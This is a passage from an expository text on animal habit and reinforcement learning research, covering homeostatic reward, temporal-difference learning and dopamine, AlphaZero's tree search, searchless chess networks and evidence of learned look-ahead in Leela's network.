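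An omission test gave a similar result. The drink came every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. A mouse that never pressed would collect about 180 drinks in the hour, and one that pressed at least every 19 seconds would get none. Mice with longer training pressed more and collected fewer drinks. They also pressed more in a test without rewards the next day.

In other mice, the researchers used a drug to reduce activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier studies had linked to habits. Mice trained for seven days then adjusted to both changes, much as briefly trained mice did. This suggests that they had kept their knowledge of the outcome, even though it no longer guided their pressing without the drug.

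The 1983 rats also had only two sessions on an interval schedule, yet they were already insensitive to devaluation. Differences in species, earlier training and method of devaluation may all contribute, and no particular number of sessions marks the start of a habit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* (2022), note that researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect of long training on ratio schedules. The effect is even harder to find in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits. In one, people were as sensitive to devaluation after three days of training as after one, and the data favoured, by a factor of about four, a model in which training length had no effect.

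### Whether insensitivity shows a habit

Researchers usually infer a habit when they find no difference between devalued and valued conditions. Balleine and Dezfouli object that an animal would produce the same result if it were confused, forgetful or unable to combine what it knew with what it wanted. The rats that had not tasted their sugar again are an example, since a second taste was enough to change their behaviour. A small or noisy study can also miss a real difference. Watson and colleagues add that pressing fades during an extinction test, so the result can depend on how many minutes the researchers analyse.

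The mouse study is less open to this criticism than most because Manusky and colleagues found a clear difference between the training groups in how much devaluation affected them. Only the stronger claim, that longer training made the mice completely insensitive to devaluation, depends on finding no effect.

Group averages can mislead in the other direction. Watson and colleagues describe a study of people in which about a third responded less for a devalued food and the rest barely changed. The average difference was statistically significant, so a standard analysis would have classed the whole group as goal-directed.

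Sometimes the devaluation itself is too weak. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that many people researchers had classed as habitual still wanted the outcome. It cites smokers who kept working for cigarettes after smoking their fill because they knew they would want more later. Weak devaluation probably doesn't explain the mice's behaviour, because the same procedure made fully trained mice press less once the drug had lowered activity in the dorsolateral striatum.

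The psychologist Jan De Houwer suggests that apparent habits may serve goals that researchers have overlooked. For example, regular cinema-goers who eat stale popcorn may feel that a film is incomplete without it. Powers's test has the same weakness as the habit research, since it can only rule out variables that the experimenter thinks of. Watson and colleagues reply to De Houwer that people also make mistakes that serve no current goal, such as driving to work at the weekend when they meant to visit a friend.

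One remedy is to look for positive signs of habit, such as fast, uniform movements or responses that depend on a particular cue. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned which of two levers went with which cue. In the extinction test, an aversion to the pellets did not reduce their pressing. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because the rats still chose the correct lever for each cue. When the pellets returned, rats with the aversion pressed less, so the devaluation had worked.

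Habits can also show under time pressure. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) in which people learned a different key for each of four signals. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the signals. People who had practised the original keys for 4,000 trials over four days often pressed the old key when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but pressed the new one when they had more time. People with little practice did not make these errors even when hurried.

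## Hunger, thirst and dopamine as measures of progress

In the lever-pressing example, a pellet was assigned a value of 9 units to the rat. Theories of reinforcement learning, which describe how agents learn from reward, usually also start with a number that the theorist chooses. A real rat's body and brain must produce these values. The rat also has to do many things before it eats, most of which bring no food. To learn which were worthwhile, it needs signs of progress long before the pellet arrives.

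### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the body's set points for such things as water, glucose and temperature. They revive an idea that the psychologist Clark Hull put forward in the 1940s. Drive is the distance between the body's state and its set point, and the reward from an outcome is the reduction in drive that it brings. If h is the animal's water level, K the amount that a drink adds and D the drive, then

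reward = D(h) − D(h + K).

Suppose that the set point is 100, that drive is the squared distance from it, and that a drink adds 20.

| Water level before drinking | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

Suppose an animal's set point for hydration is 100 and a drink adds 20. If the animal starts at 90, the drink takes it from 10 below the set point to 10 above, which is no improvement. If it starts at 100, the same drink is a punishment because it leaves the animal 20 above the set point.

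Squaring the distance also makes the animal cautious, as it did the cyclist. At a water level of 60, a guaranteed drink of 20 gives a reward of 1,200, while a 50% chance of a drink of 40 gives 800 on average. Keramati and Gutkin count this in the theory's favour, because animals often avoid risk.

With several needs, drive becomes a distance in a space with one dimension per need. The general formula raises each deviation to the power n, adds the results and takes the mth root. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need gives the squared distance used above, but two needs interfere with each other. The drink that gives a reward of 1,200 at a water level of 60 gives only about 613 if the animal's food reserves are also 40 below their set point. This matches evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium deficiency reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

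### Why such an animal should discount

In this theory, an animal that seeks reward also keeps its body stable, provided that it discounts the future. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the rewards are D₀ − D₁, D₁ − D₂ and so on. Each later drive appears twice in the sum, once as a loss and once, a step later and slightly discounted, as a gain. For any path that ends at the set point, this leaves

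total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal cannot change D₀, so if γ is less than 1, the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward is also the one with the smallest discounted sum of deviations.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an animal at 60 has two drinks available. If it starts immediately and takes one drink per step, it earns 1,200 + 0.9 × 400 = 1,560. If it waits one step first, it earns 0.9 × 1,200 + 0.81 × 400 = 1,404. Without discounting, both plans earn 1,600. The animal would also earn 1,600 if it first dehydrated to 20, because it would lose 4,800 in falling to 20 and regain all of it in returning to 60.

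Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, and offer this as a reason why animals do, but their argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. The imaginary agent in the thermostat example was penalised for its error at every moment. An animal penalised this way would prefer to drink at once even without discounting, because its later drives would add up to 400 instead of 2,000. The proof therefore shows only that an animal rewarded for reducing its drive should discount, not that every animal that regulates its body must.

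### Warming up in advance

Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use as a test, rats received an ethanol injection every day after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to start warming up at the cue.

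A simulated animal that learned from drive reduction could warm up before its temperature fell, which a plain thermostat cannot do because it needs an error before it acts. When the animal noticed the cue, it had to choose between warming up and doing nothing. Warming up pushed its temperature slightly above the set point at first but prevented a larger fall later, so it was the better choice over the following day.

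*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) suggests that fever may work on the same principle. A higher temperature is itself a deviation, but it helps the body fight an infection and so reduces the total deviation in the long run. The paper also says the problem differs from ordinary control because the penalty depends only on the animal's internal state, while most of its actions affect the outside world. To regulate its water level, for example, the animal has to walk to a river.

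### Water by mouth and by tube

A drink takes time to reach the blood, but animals learn from it immediately. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a food or drink will do for the body, then calculates the reward from this estimate. The body's actual state changes only with what the animal absorbs.

They tested this against a 1969 experiment by David McFarland. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The first group soon switched to the yellow key and then pecked less and less as their thirst went away. The second group never switched to it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. In a related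 test, McFarland delivered water by both routes in different proportions, and only the total amount determined when the animals stopped.

The simulation reproduced both results. Learning made pecking rise, and the approach to the set point made it fall, so a theory with only one of these processes would have missed half of the pattern. The tube case also shows that an animal with an intact goal and an effective action can still fail if it lacks a timely signal that the action has worked.

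A wrong estimate of what a food provides causes a different failure. Animals seek saccharin even though it has no calories, perhaps because its sweetness leads them to expect some. For very tasty foods, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward that doesn't depend on need. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, and each portion adds an amount K, the bonus is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K). With a K of 20 and a bonus of 400, the animal behaves as if its set point were 110 instead of 100. The simulated animals overate, but this is weak support for the theory because the bonus was added to produce overeating.

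### What drive reduction leaves out

Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates. They say extending it to company or novelty remains a key challenge, and acknowledge that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. The theory also uses a fixed set point, although drug tolerance may involve one that moves.

Some physiologists doubt that the body has set points. They think body weight, for example, settles wherever opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that a theorist can describe such a system with an energy function whose lowest point is where the system settles, and treat that point as the set point. This makes the mathematics usable, but it doesn't show that anything in the body stores that value. The proportional thermostat settled below the temperature on its dial, so the point where a system settles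 can differ from the value stored in it.

An animal also cannot learn that a state is deadly by visiting it. In simulations that began 30 units from the set point, animals chose randomly at first but rarely went far in one direction before stepping back and learning that the way back was better. The largest deviation among 100,000 simulated animals over 1,500 trials was 61 units. But each action moved them by only one unit, so every mistake was reversible, whereas eating a poisonous berry can kill an animal.

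Lopez and Paredes-Olay's results with thirsty rats also fit the theory poorly. An agent that predicts what pressing will deliver, and calculates the reward from its present state, should press harder as soon as it becomes thirsty. The rats did so only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty.

### Learning from the next prediction

An animal rewarded for drinking still has to learn the value of the steps that lead to water. Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed, estimates these values by comparing successive predictions.

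A state's value covers the reward r on the next step and everything that follows, which is the value of the next state. Correct values therefore satisfy

V(now) = r + γ × V(next).

During learning the two sides usually differ. The difference is the prediction error,

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now),

and the agent corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of it, the learning rate:

new V(now) = old V(now) + α × δ.

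Suppose state A always leads to state B, and B to a reward of 1, after which the trial ends. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and all values start at 0. A appears without warning, and the value of the time before it stays at 0. The error when B appears changes the value of A, and the error when the reward arrives changes the value of B.

| Trial | Error when A appears | Error when B appears | Error at the reward | Value of A afterwards | Value of B afterwards |
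|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first trial the agent learns only about B. On the second, B already has value, so A gains value too, although no reward has ever directly followed it. The agent doesn't need to remember the whole sequence when the reward comes. The errors in each trial add up to 1, but over training they move from the reward to the earliest sign of it. If the reward doesn't arrive on a trial after long training, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

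Keramati and Gutkin use drive reduction as the r in this equation. A lever or a tone, which satisfies no need, can then acquire value from the food that follows. When there is no reward and no discounting, the error is the change in value from one moment to the next. *E. coli* also compares the present with the recent past, but it compares concentrations it has sensed rather than learned predictions.

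### The recordings of 1997

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release in the striatum and elsewhere. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of these neurons in monkeys with the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. The neurons fired in a burst when the monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they responded to the signal instead of the juice. If the juice did not come when it was due, their activity fell below its usual level at that moment.

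These are the first and last rows of the table, and the missing reward is a third case. Later experiments have provided data for the rows in between. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine signals in 13 mice as they learned that an odour often came before water. Over five daily sessions, the dopamine response to the water gradually shrank and the response to the odour grew.

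Such recordings show that dopamine resembles a prediction error in these tasks. Another quantity could change in the same way, so researchers who doubt the theory have looked for situations in which the two would differ.

### Looking back from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a rival to temporal-difference learning called the adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). Under ANCCR, the animal looks back from a reward for what might have caused it, and dopamine marks events that matter for this search. In temporal-difference learning, the animal instead predicts what will follow a cue.

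The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and receives ten rewards, each just after a tone. Looking forward, a tone leads to a reward 10% of the time. Looking back, a tone came before every reward. An animal that stores the backward figure can still make predictions by Bayes' rule:

chance of reward after a tone = chance that a tone came before a reward × (rewards / tones) = 100% × 10/100 = 10%.

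The 2022 paper argued that this model explained mouse dopamine signals that temporal-difference learning could not, particularly in experiments that weakened the connection between a cue and its reward.

### Free water and announced water

Qian and colleagues designed an experiment of this type with an added control. Odour A led to water 75% of the time, odour B never did, and in 40% of trials nothing happened. After five sessions they split the mice into three groups. One continued as before. The second received water without warning in 75% of the formerly empty trials. The third received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, preceded it.

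In both groups given extra water, the chance of water in trials without odour A rose from 0 to 0.5. A common measure of contingency, the chance of a reward with the cue minus the chance without it, therefore fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. But only the mice given unannounced water licked less in anticipation when they smelled odour A. Their dopamine response to A also fell much further than it did in the mice given announced water.

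The prediction error when odour A appears is the discounted value just after it minus the value just before it. Unannounced water can come at any time, which makes waiting more valuable and the odour less of an improvement. Announced water always comes some time after odour C, so its discounted value adds less to the value of waiting.

This explanation works only with suitable assumptions about how a mouse represents the gap between trials. Temporal-difference learning predicts no change in either group if the gap has no value, and a similar fall in both if the mouse times the gap perfectly. The best match came from a model in which the mouse becomes steadily more confident that the next trial is near. In the group with unannounced water, mice that smelled odour B stopped licking and then slowly started again, as this model implies.

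The researchers trained small neural networks to predict value from only the sequence of odours and water, to address the possible objection that they had chosen a representation because it fitted. The networks developed similar representations by themselves. The researchers also tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced the difference between the groups. This rules out the model as they ran it, but a modified version might still explain the difference if mice partly confuse odours A and C, since water after C would then partly count as water after A.

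### Ten times fewer trials

In the worked example, the value of B passes 0.8 on the third trial whether the trials are a minute or an hour apart. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested whether real learning is also unaffected by spacing. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water shortly afterwards. The gap before the next tone differed between groups.

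| Gap between trials | Average trials to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 176 | 88 min |
| 60 s | 94 | 94 min |
| 300 s | 16.7 | 84 min |
| 600 s | 8.8 | 88 min |
| 3,600 s | 3.6 | 216 min |

When trials were up to ten minutes apart, mice took about the same total time to learn, regardless of how many trials that time included, so leaving out nine trials in ten did not slow learning. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule and appeared before the mice began to lick in anticipation. The rule failed when trials were an hour apart. It predicted learning in 1.3 trials, but the mice needed more.

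Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with one-minute gaps but only six trials a day learned as slowly per trial as those with fifty, so neither fatigue nor a full stomach explained the slow learning. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't speed up their learning. When sugar followed only half of the tones, mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94, so what mattered was the time between rewards rather than the time between tones.

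ANCCR predicts this because the animal updates its backward estimate only when a reward arrives. If rewards are ten times rarer, each must count ten times as much for the estimate to cover the same stretch of the past. A temporal-difference model whose learning rate also grew with the time between rewards came close to matching the behaviour, but not the final size of the dopamine response. Burke and colleagues fairly call this change ad hoc, since nothing in the algorithm requires it. Still, the spacing results mainly concern how fast animals learn, so they are stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against learning from prediction errors.

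Their data on missing rewards challenge the standard theory more directly. In the worked example, if the reward failed to arrive on trial 4, the error would be −0.875, which is larger in size than the error of 0.5 at A on that trial. The dip in dopamine when a reward is missing should therefore appear at least as early as the response to the cue. In mice that were rewarded half the time, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip emerged only after about 107. The simple version of the theory cannot explain this delay, but a version in which animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn exactly when could explain it.

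### Erasing a memory with rewards

If an animal stores a backward memory and revises it only at rewards, cues without rewards should leave the memory intact, while rewards without the cue should erase it. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar half the time.

One group of mice then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped responding. A second group also heard A without sugar, but these trials were mixed with others in which B still led to sugar. Later, sugar stopped following B for both groups, and then the researchers restored the original arrangement. The first group responded to A again within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never responded to A again.

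Supporters of prediction-error theories usually explain rapid relearning by supposing that the animal forms a second memory for a new situation and keeps the old one. Some of these models could also explain the slow group, because the rewarded B trials made the situation seem unchanged. A third group was designed to distinguish between the theories. These mice first stopped responding to A in sessions without any reward, and received sugar after tone B only on later days. These models predict that the old memory should already have been preserved by then, but these mice were also slow to relearn A. This is strong evidence against the idea that what the animal infers while a cue goes unrewarded determines whether the old memory survives.

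In another experiment, the researchers used light to suppress the dopamine neurons whenever sugar followed tone B, and the mice kept their memory of tone A. This shows that dopamine at the time of a reward affects what the animal remembers, which recording dopamine alone could not show. It is less clear what the dopamine signals, because the light pushed dopamine below its normal level and made the mice respond less to both tones. The sugar may have seemed worthless to them.

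### A circuit that subtracts

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the temporal difference calculation in the brain in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. They used light to activate D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. In mice with no training in the task, a pulse of this activity made dopamine neurons fire in a burst and then, after a delay, fire less than usual.

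This response is enough to compute a difference over time. If the D1 neurons carry the value of the current state, the burst adds the present value, V(next), and the delayed dip subtracts the earlier one, V(now). The ratio of burst to dip sets the discount factor, γ. If the burst is 0.9 times as strong as the dip, the result is 0.9 × V(next) − V(now), so γ is 0.9. A mouse with a weaker burst relative to the dip would have a lower γ and so be more impatient.

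The experiment shows that the circuit can compute a temporal difference before the animal has learned anything. It doesn't show whether animals rely on this computation in ordinary learning. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Namboodiri responds that the finding doesn't entirely rule out ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the present and the previous state. The study measured the mice's facial expressions, and the neuroscientist Kauê Costa would like to see the stimulation change what they choose.

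### Dopamine that climbs towards a goal

After long training in the worked example, no errors occur between the appearance of A and the reward. Yet dopamine often rises steadily as animals run along a familiar track towards a reward. Some researchers have taken these ramps to mean that dopamine carries value itself, because value also increases along the way.

Another proposal keeps the prediction error but gives the animal two estimates of value. One comes quickly from a mental map of the distance to the goal, and the other builds up slowly through temporal-difference learning. The error is a mixture of both estimates for the next place minus the slow estimate for the present one. Suppose the slow estimates are still 0, the map gives values of 0.5 far from the goal and 0.9 close to it, and each estimate has half the weight. The error then rises from 0.25 to 0.45 along the track. In simulations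 this speeds up learning, because the map trains the slower system. The proposal also predicts that dopamine ramps will fade once the slow estimates have caught up, and they do fade in mice that run the same track for many sessions. The two systems resemble those behind goal-directed and habitual behaviour in rats, except that here they work together.

Dopamine ramps also depend on the length of the gap between runs. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes experiments in which mice ran along a virtual hallway for sugar. Ramps appeared when the gap was short and disappeared when it was long, although the mice ran towards the reward about equally fast in both conditions. A map of the hallway is the same in both, so the proposal with two estimates needs a further assumption to explain the difference.

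### Salt and bodily need

All these experiments use water or sugar that the animal already wants. According to Mesa, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw thinks it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. Salt is a good way to study this, because an animal's need for it can change within hours. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions, but they drink them eagerly after a drug has depleted their sodium, and their dopamine neurons then respond to the taste.

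*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) simulated these rats with Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The simulated rats estimated from a drink's taste how much sodium it would restore, calculated the reduction in drive, and learned from the prediction error. The researchers adjusted the model until potassium made up about a tenth of what the simulated rats drank when sodium was also available, as in real animals. Real rats like lithium as much as sodium, although lithium does nothing for the deficit, and *E. coli* makes a similar mistake with methyl-aspartate. The simulated rats also liked the two salts equally, but this match was built in, because the model assumed that the salts taste alike.

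The dopamine results are better evidence, because the researchers had fitted the model only to drinking. Its prediction errors grew with deprivation and shrank as the rats recovered, as the measured signals do. Many other theories would predict changes in the same direction, including older ones that multiply the need by the size of the reward. Testing large drinks could distinguish Keramati and Gutkin's theory from these older ones. For an animal with a water level of 60 and a set point of 100, their theory gives drinks of 40, 60 and 80 reward values of 1,600, 1,200 and 0, while multiplying the need of 40 by the amount drunk gives 1,600, 2,400 and 3,200.

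## A chess program and its evaluation of positions

Programmers can print out the score a chess program gives a position, whereas Keramati and Gutkin had to guess how an animal's brain scores a drink. One example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

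AlphaZero receives a reward only at the end of a game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In chess, this reward measures exactly what the programmers want, which is not true of every training score. But a game can last a hundred moves, so the program has to evaluate positions long before the result is known.

The program evaluates a position with a neural network, which produces two outputs. The first is a value that estimates the expected result. For example, a position that leads to 45% wins, 30% draws and 25% losses should have a value of 0.2. The second is a probability for each legal move. The program uses these probabilities as a list of suggested moves.

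The third part is a tree search, which tries out moves in a model of the game. The model is the rules of chess, supplied by the programmers. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search includes the result in the running average of every move along the line.

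To decide which move to follow at each point, the search gives every legal move a score and takes the highest. The formula appears in Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, with the same constants as in AlphaZero:

score = Q + P × √N / (1 + n) × (1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through this move, on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw ½ and a win 1. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of times it has tried any move from this position. The last bracket hardly matters in a small search, since it rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations. A move therefore scores well if it has led to good positions so far, or if the network gives it a high probability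 and the search has rarely tried it. On the opponent's turn, the search uses the same formula from the opponent's side.

### Seven simulations by hand

Suppose there are only two moves, and the network gives a probability of 0.6 to capturing a pawn and 0.4 to a quiet move. Untried moves start with a Q of 0, so the two moves tie in the first simulation, and we can choose the capture.

| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of quiet move | Move tried | New evaluation | Average for that move |
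|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Capture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | Capture | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | Quiet | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | Quiet | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | Quiet | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.88 | Quiet | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.84 | Capture | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The capture looks even at first, but the second simulation goes one move deeper and finds a strong reply. The capture's average falls to 0.3, and the search switches to the quiet move. By the seventh simulation, the capture has gone untried for so long that the second term of the formula outweighs its low average. The search then tries the capture again and finds it even worse than the earlier simulations indicated.

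AlphaZero plays the move that its search tried most often. Here that is the quiet move, by four tries to three. Without the search, the network would have captured the pawn.

### Correcting the move and correcting the network

The search corrects the network's suggestion before the program moves. A slower loop corrects the network itself. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the network to reduce

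(z − v)² − Σ π × ln p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the result of the game, v the value that the network gave the position, π each move's share of the search's tries, and p the network's probability for that move. In the example, training would push the network's probability for the quiet move from 40% towards 4/7, or 57%. If the network had valued the position at 0.2 and the program went on to win, the squared error would be 0.64, and training would raise the value. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning corrects a prediction towards the next one, whereas AlphaZero waits for the final result.

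The next search uses better suggestions and evaluations, so it produces better training targets. Either loop can also limit the other, because the search relies on the network's evaluations and the network learns its suggestions from the search.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) measured how well a trained AlphaZero plays without its search. The results are given as Elo ratings, in which a player 100 points ahead of an opponent should score about 64%. AlphaZero's rating was 2,470 with 400 simulations per move, 1,992 with only the network's values, and 1,777 with only the network's suggested moves. So the network had learned much of what the searches found in training, but the full program would still score about 98% against the version that used only the suggested moves.

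### The results of 2017 and what followed

AlphaZero started from random play and trained for nine hours on 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips playing the games and 64 newer ones training the network. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a champion program that judged positions by features people had designed and tuned. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The two programs ran on very different hardware, so the match compared whole systems, not just two ways of evaluating positions.

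AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero could manage with so few because its network directed the search to the most promising moves. They also suggest that averaging evaluations helped, because errors in individual evaluations tend to cancel out. Stockfish's search assumed best play by both sides, so one badly misjudged position could determine the evaluation of a whole line.

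Volunteers rebuilt the method as an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's developers kept its style of search but replaced its hand-designed evaluation with a neural network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their ratings in April 2026 as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Leela has still beaten Stockfish in some tournaments. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) attributes these victories to a newer type of network, which added more than 100 points to Leela's strength.

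The method no longer needs thousands of chips to play well. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system that reaches a rating of 3,251 in under five seconds per move on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 1,658 without search. The last tenfold increase in search, to 100,000 simulations per move, added only 137 points.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, the researcher Abram Demski uses chess programs to illustrate the difference between selection and control processes. A selection process can try many options, score each of them and output the best, so bad attempts waste only time. A control process follows a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly ten routes and keep the best one, and every turn it makes changes what it can do next.

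A chess program is a controller, since it cannot take back a move and every move affects the result. But it chooses each move by selection. In the worked example, it tried a bad capture three times in its search without losing anything on the board. A thermostat is a controller that does no selection. Demski considers putting a search inside a controller the best way known to build a very powerful one.

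We can measure how good such a system is by how well its search finds high-scoring moves in its model, or by how well it does in real games. These measures can give different results. AlphaZero's model of the rules is perfect, but its evaluations are estimates, and it has to predict an unfamiliar opponent's replies using its own network. A move can therefore score highly in the search and still lose the game.

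Demski treats the distinction between selection and control as rough. A good search is partly a controller, because each simulation takes time and the formula has to select well what to try next. Training also blurs the distinction, because it is a search for a good controller. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. This seems right for AlphaZero, since we need the idea of selection to make sense of its seven simulations and the idea of control to make sense of its match results.

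In *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint describes the same arrangement as a two-level adaptive system. A self-driving car simulates many plans for the next few seconds, picks one that avoids a collision and starts to follow it. It then observes the traffic again and makes a new plan. The inner search is a feedback loop that moves towards a good plan, and the outer loop takes the car to its destination. In a chess game, the opponent's replies close the outer loop. They are disturbances, as wind is, but the opponent chooses them to do the most harm.

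Flint points out that a system like this simulates a world that its own decisions will change. Other drivers react to a self-driving car, for example, so the car cannot forecast the traffic once and then plan around the forecast. A chess search handles this by simulating a reply to every move. Flint also warns against judging how sophisticated a system is by whether it searches internally. A tree grows towards the light, replaces lost limbs and sends its roots towards water without any search that we know of.

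### Grandmaster chess without a tree search

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a program could play strong chess without searching ahead. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, about 15 billion estimates in all. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

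The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. In fast online games it was rated 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its occasional tactical mistakes may do it more harm against programs, or that the two groups' ratings are hard to compare.

Without search, the network can fail to win even a completely winning position. Many moves in such a position have almost the same top score, and the scores don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one. The network may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or lose, even though it evaluates each move accurately. The researchers let Stockfish choose among the best moves in these positions, so the program they tested against people used some search.

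The training still depended on search, because Stockfish had searched to produce every estimate. The program also still does a simple kind of selection, since it scores every legal move before choosing. The experiment shows that a program can play very well without searching a tree of future positions during the game, if another program has already searched such trees for millions of other positions.

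*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that a searchless network trained to imitate a program that searches soon gets into positions that were rare in its training, because its stronger teacher would have avoided them. The paper proposes further training on the results of the network's own searchless games.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without an external search might still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's network. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. The best line in each puzzle was at least three moves long, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

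Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the numbers for one square with those the network produced for a slightly different position. When they did this in the tenth layer, for the square where the player's second move would land, the average effect was enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares directly involved in the first move or in the change to the position, the most influential other square would have reduced it only to about 37%.

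They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. Setting a single number in it to zero could reduce the probability from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They trained a simple program to read the player's next move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, because changing the network's internal numbers changed the move it chose. But the evidence comes from puzzles selected to require calculation, and it covers a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh move of a line, where the signal was weak, and found signs that the network also represents alternative lines. The results varied greatly with the type of position, so the network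 probably doesn't run one general search procedure.

Leela's network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. The signs of look-ahead were present in these cases too. Most of the solutions involved giving up a piece, and the last layers increasingly favoured safer play. When the researchers counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

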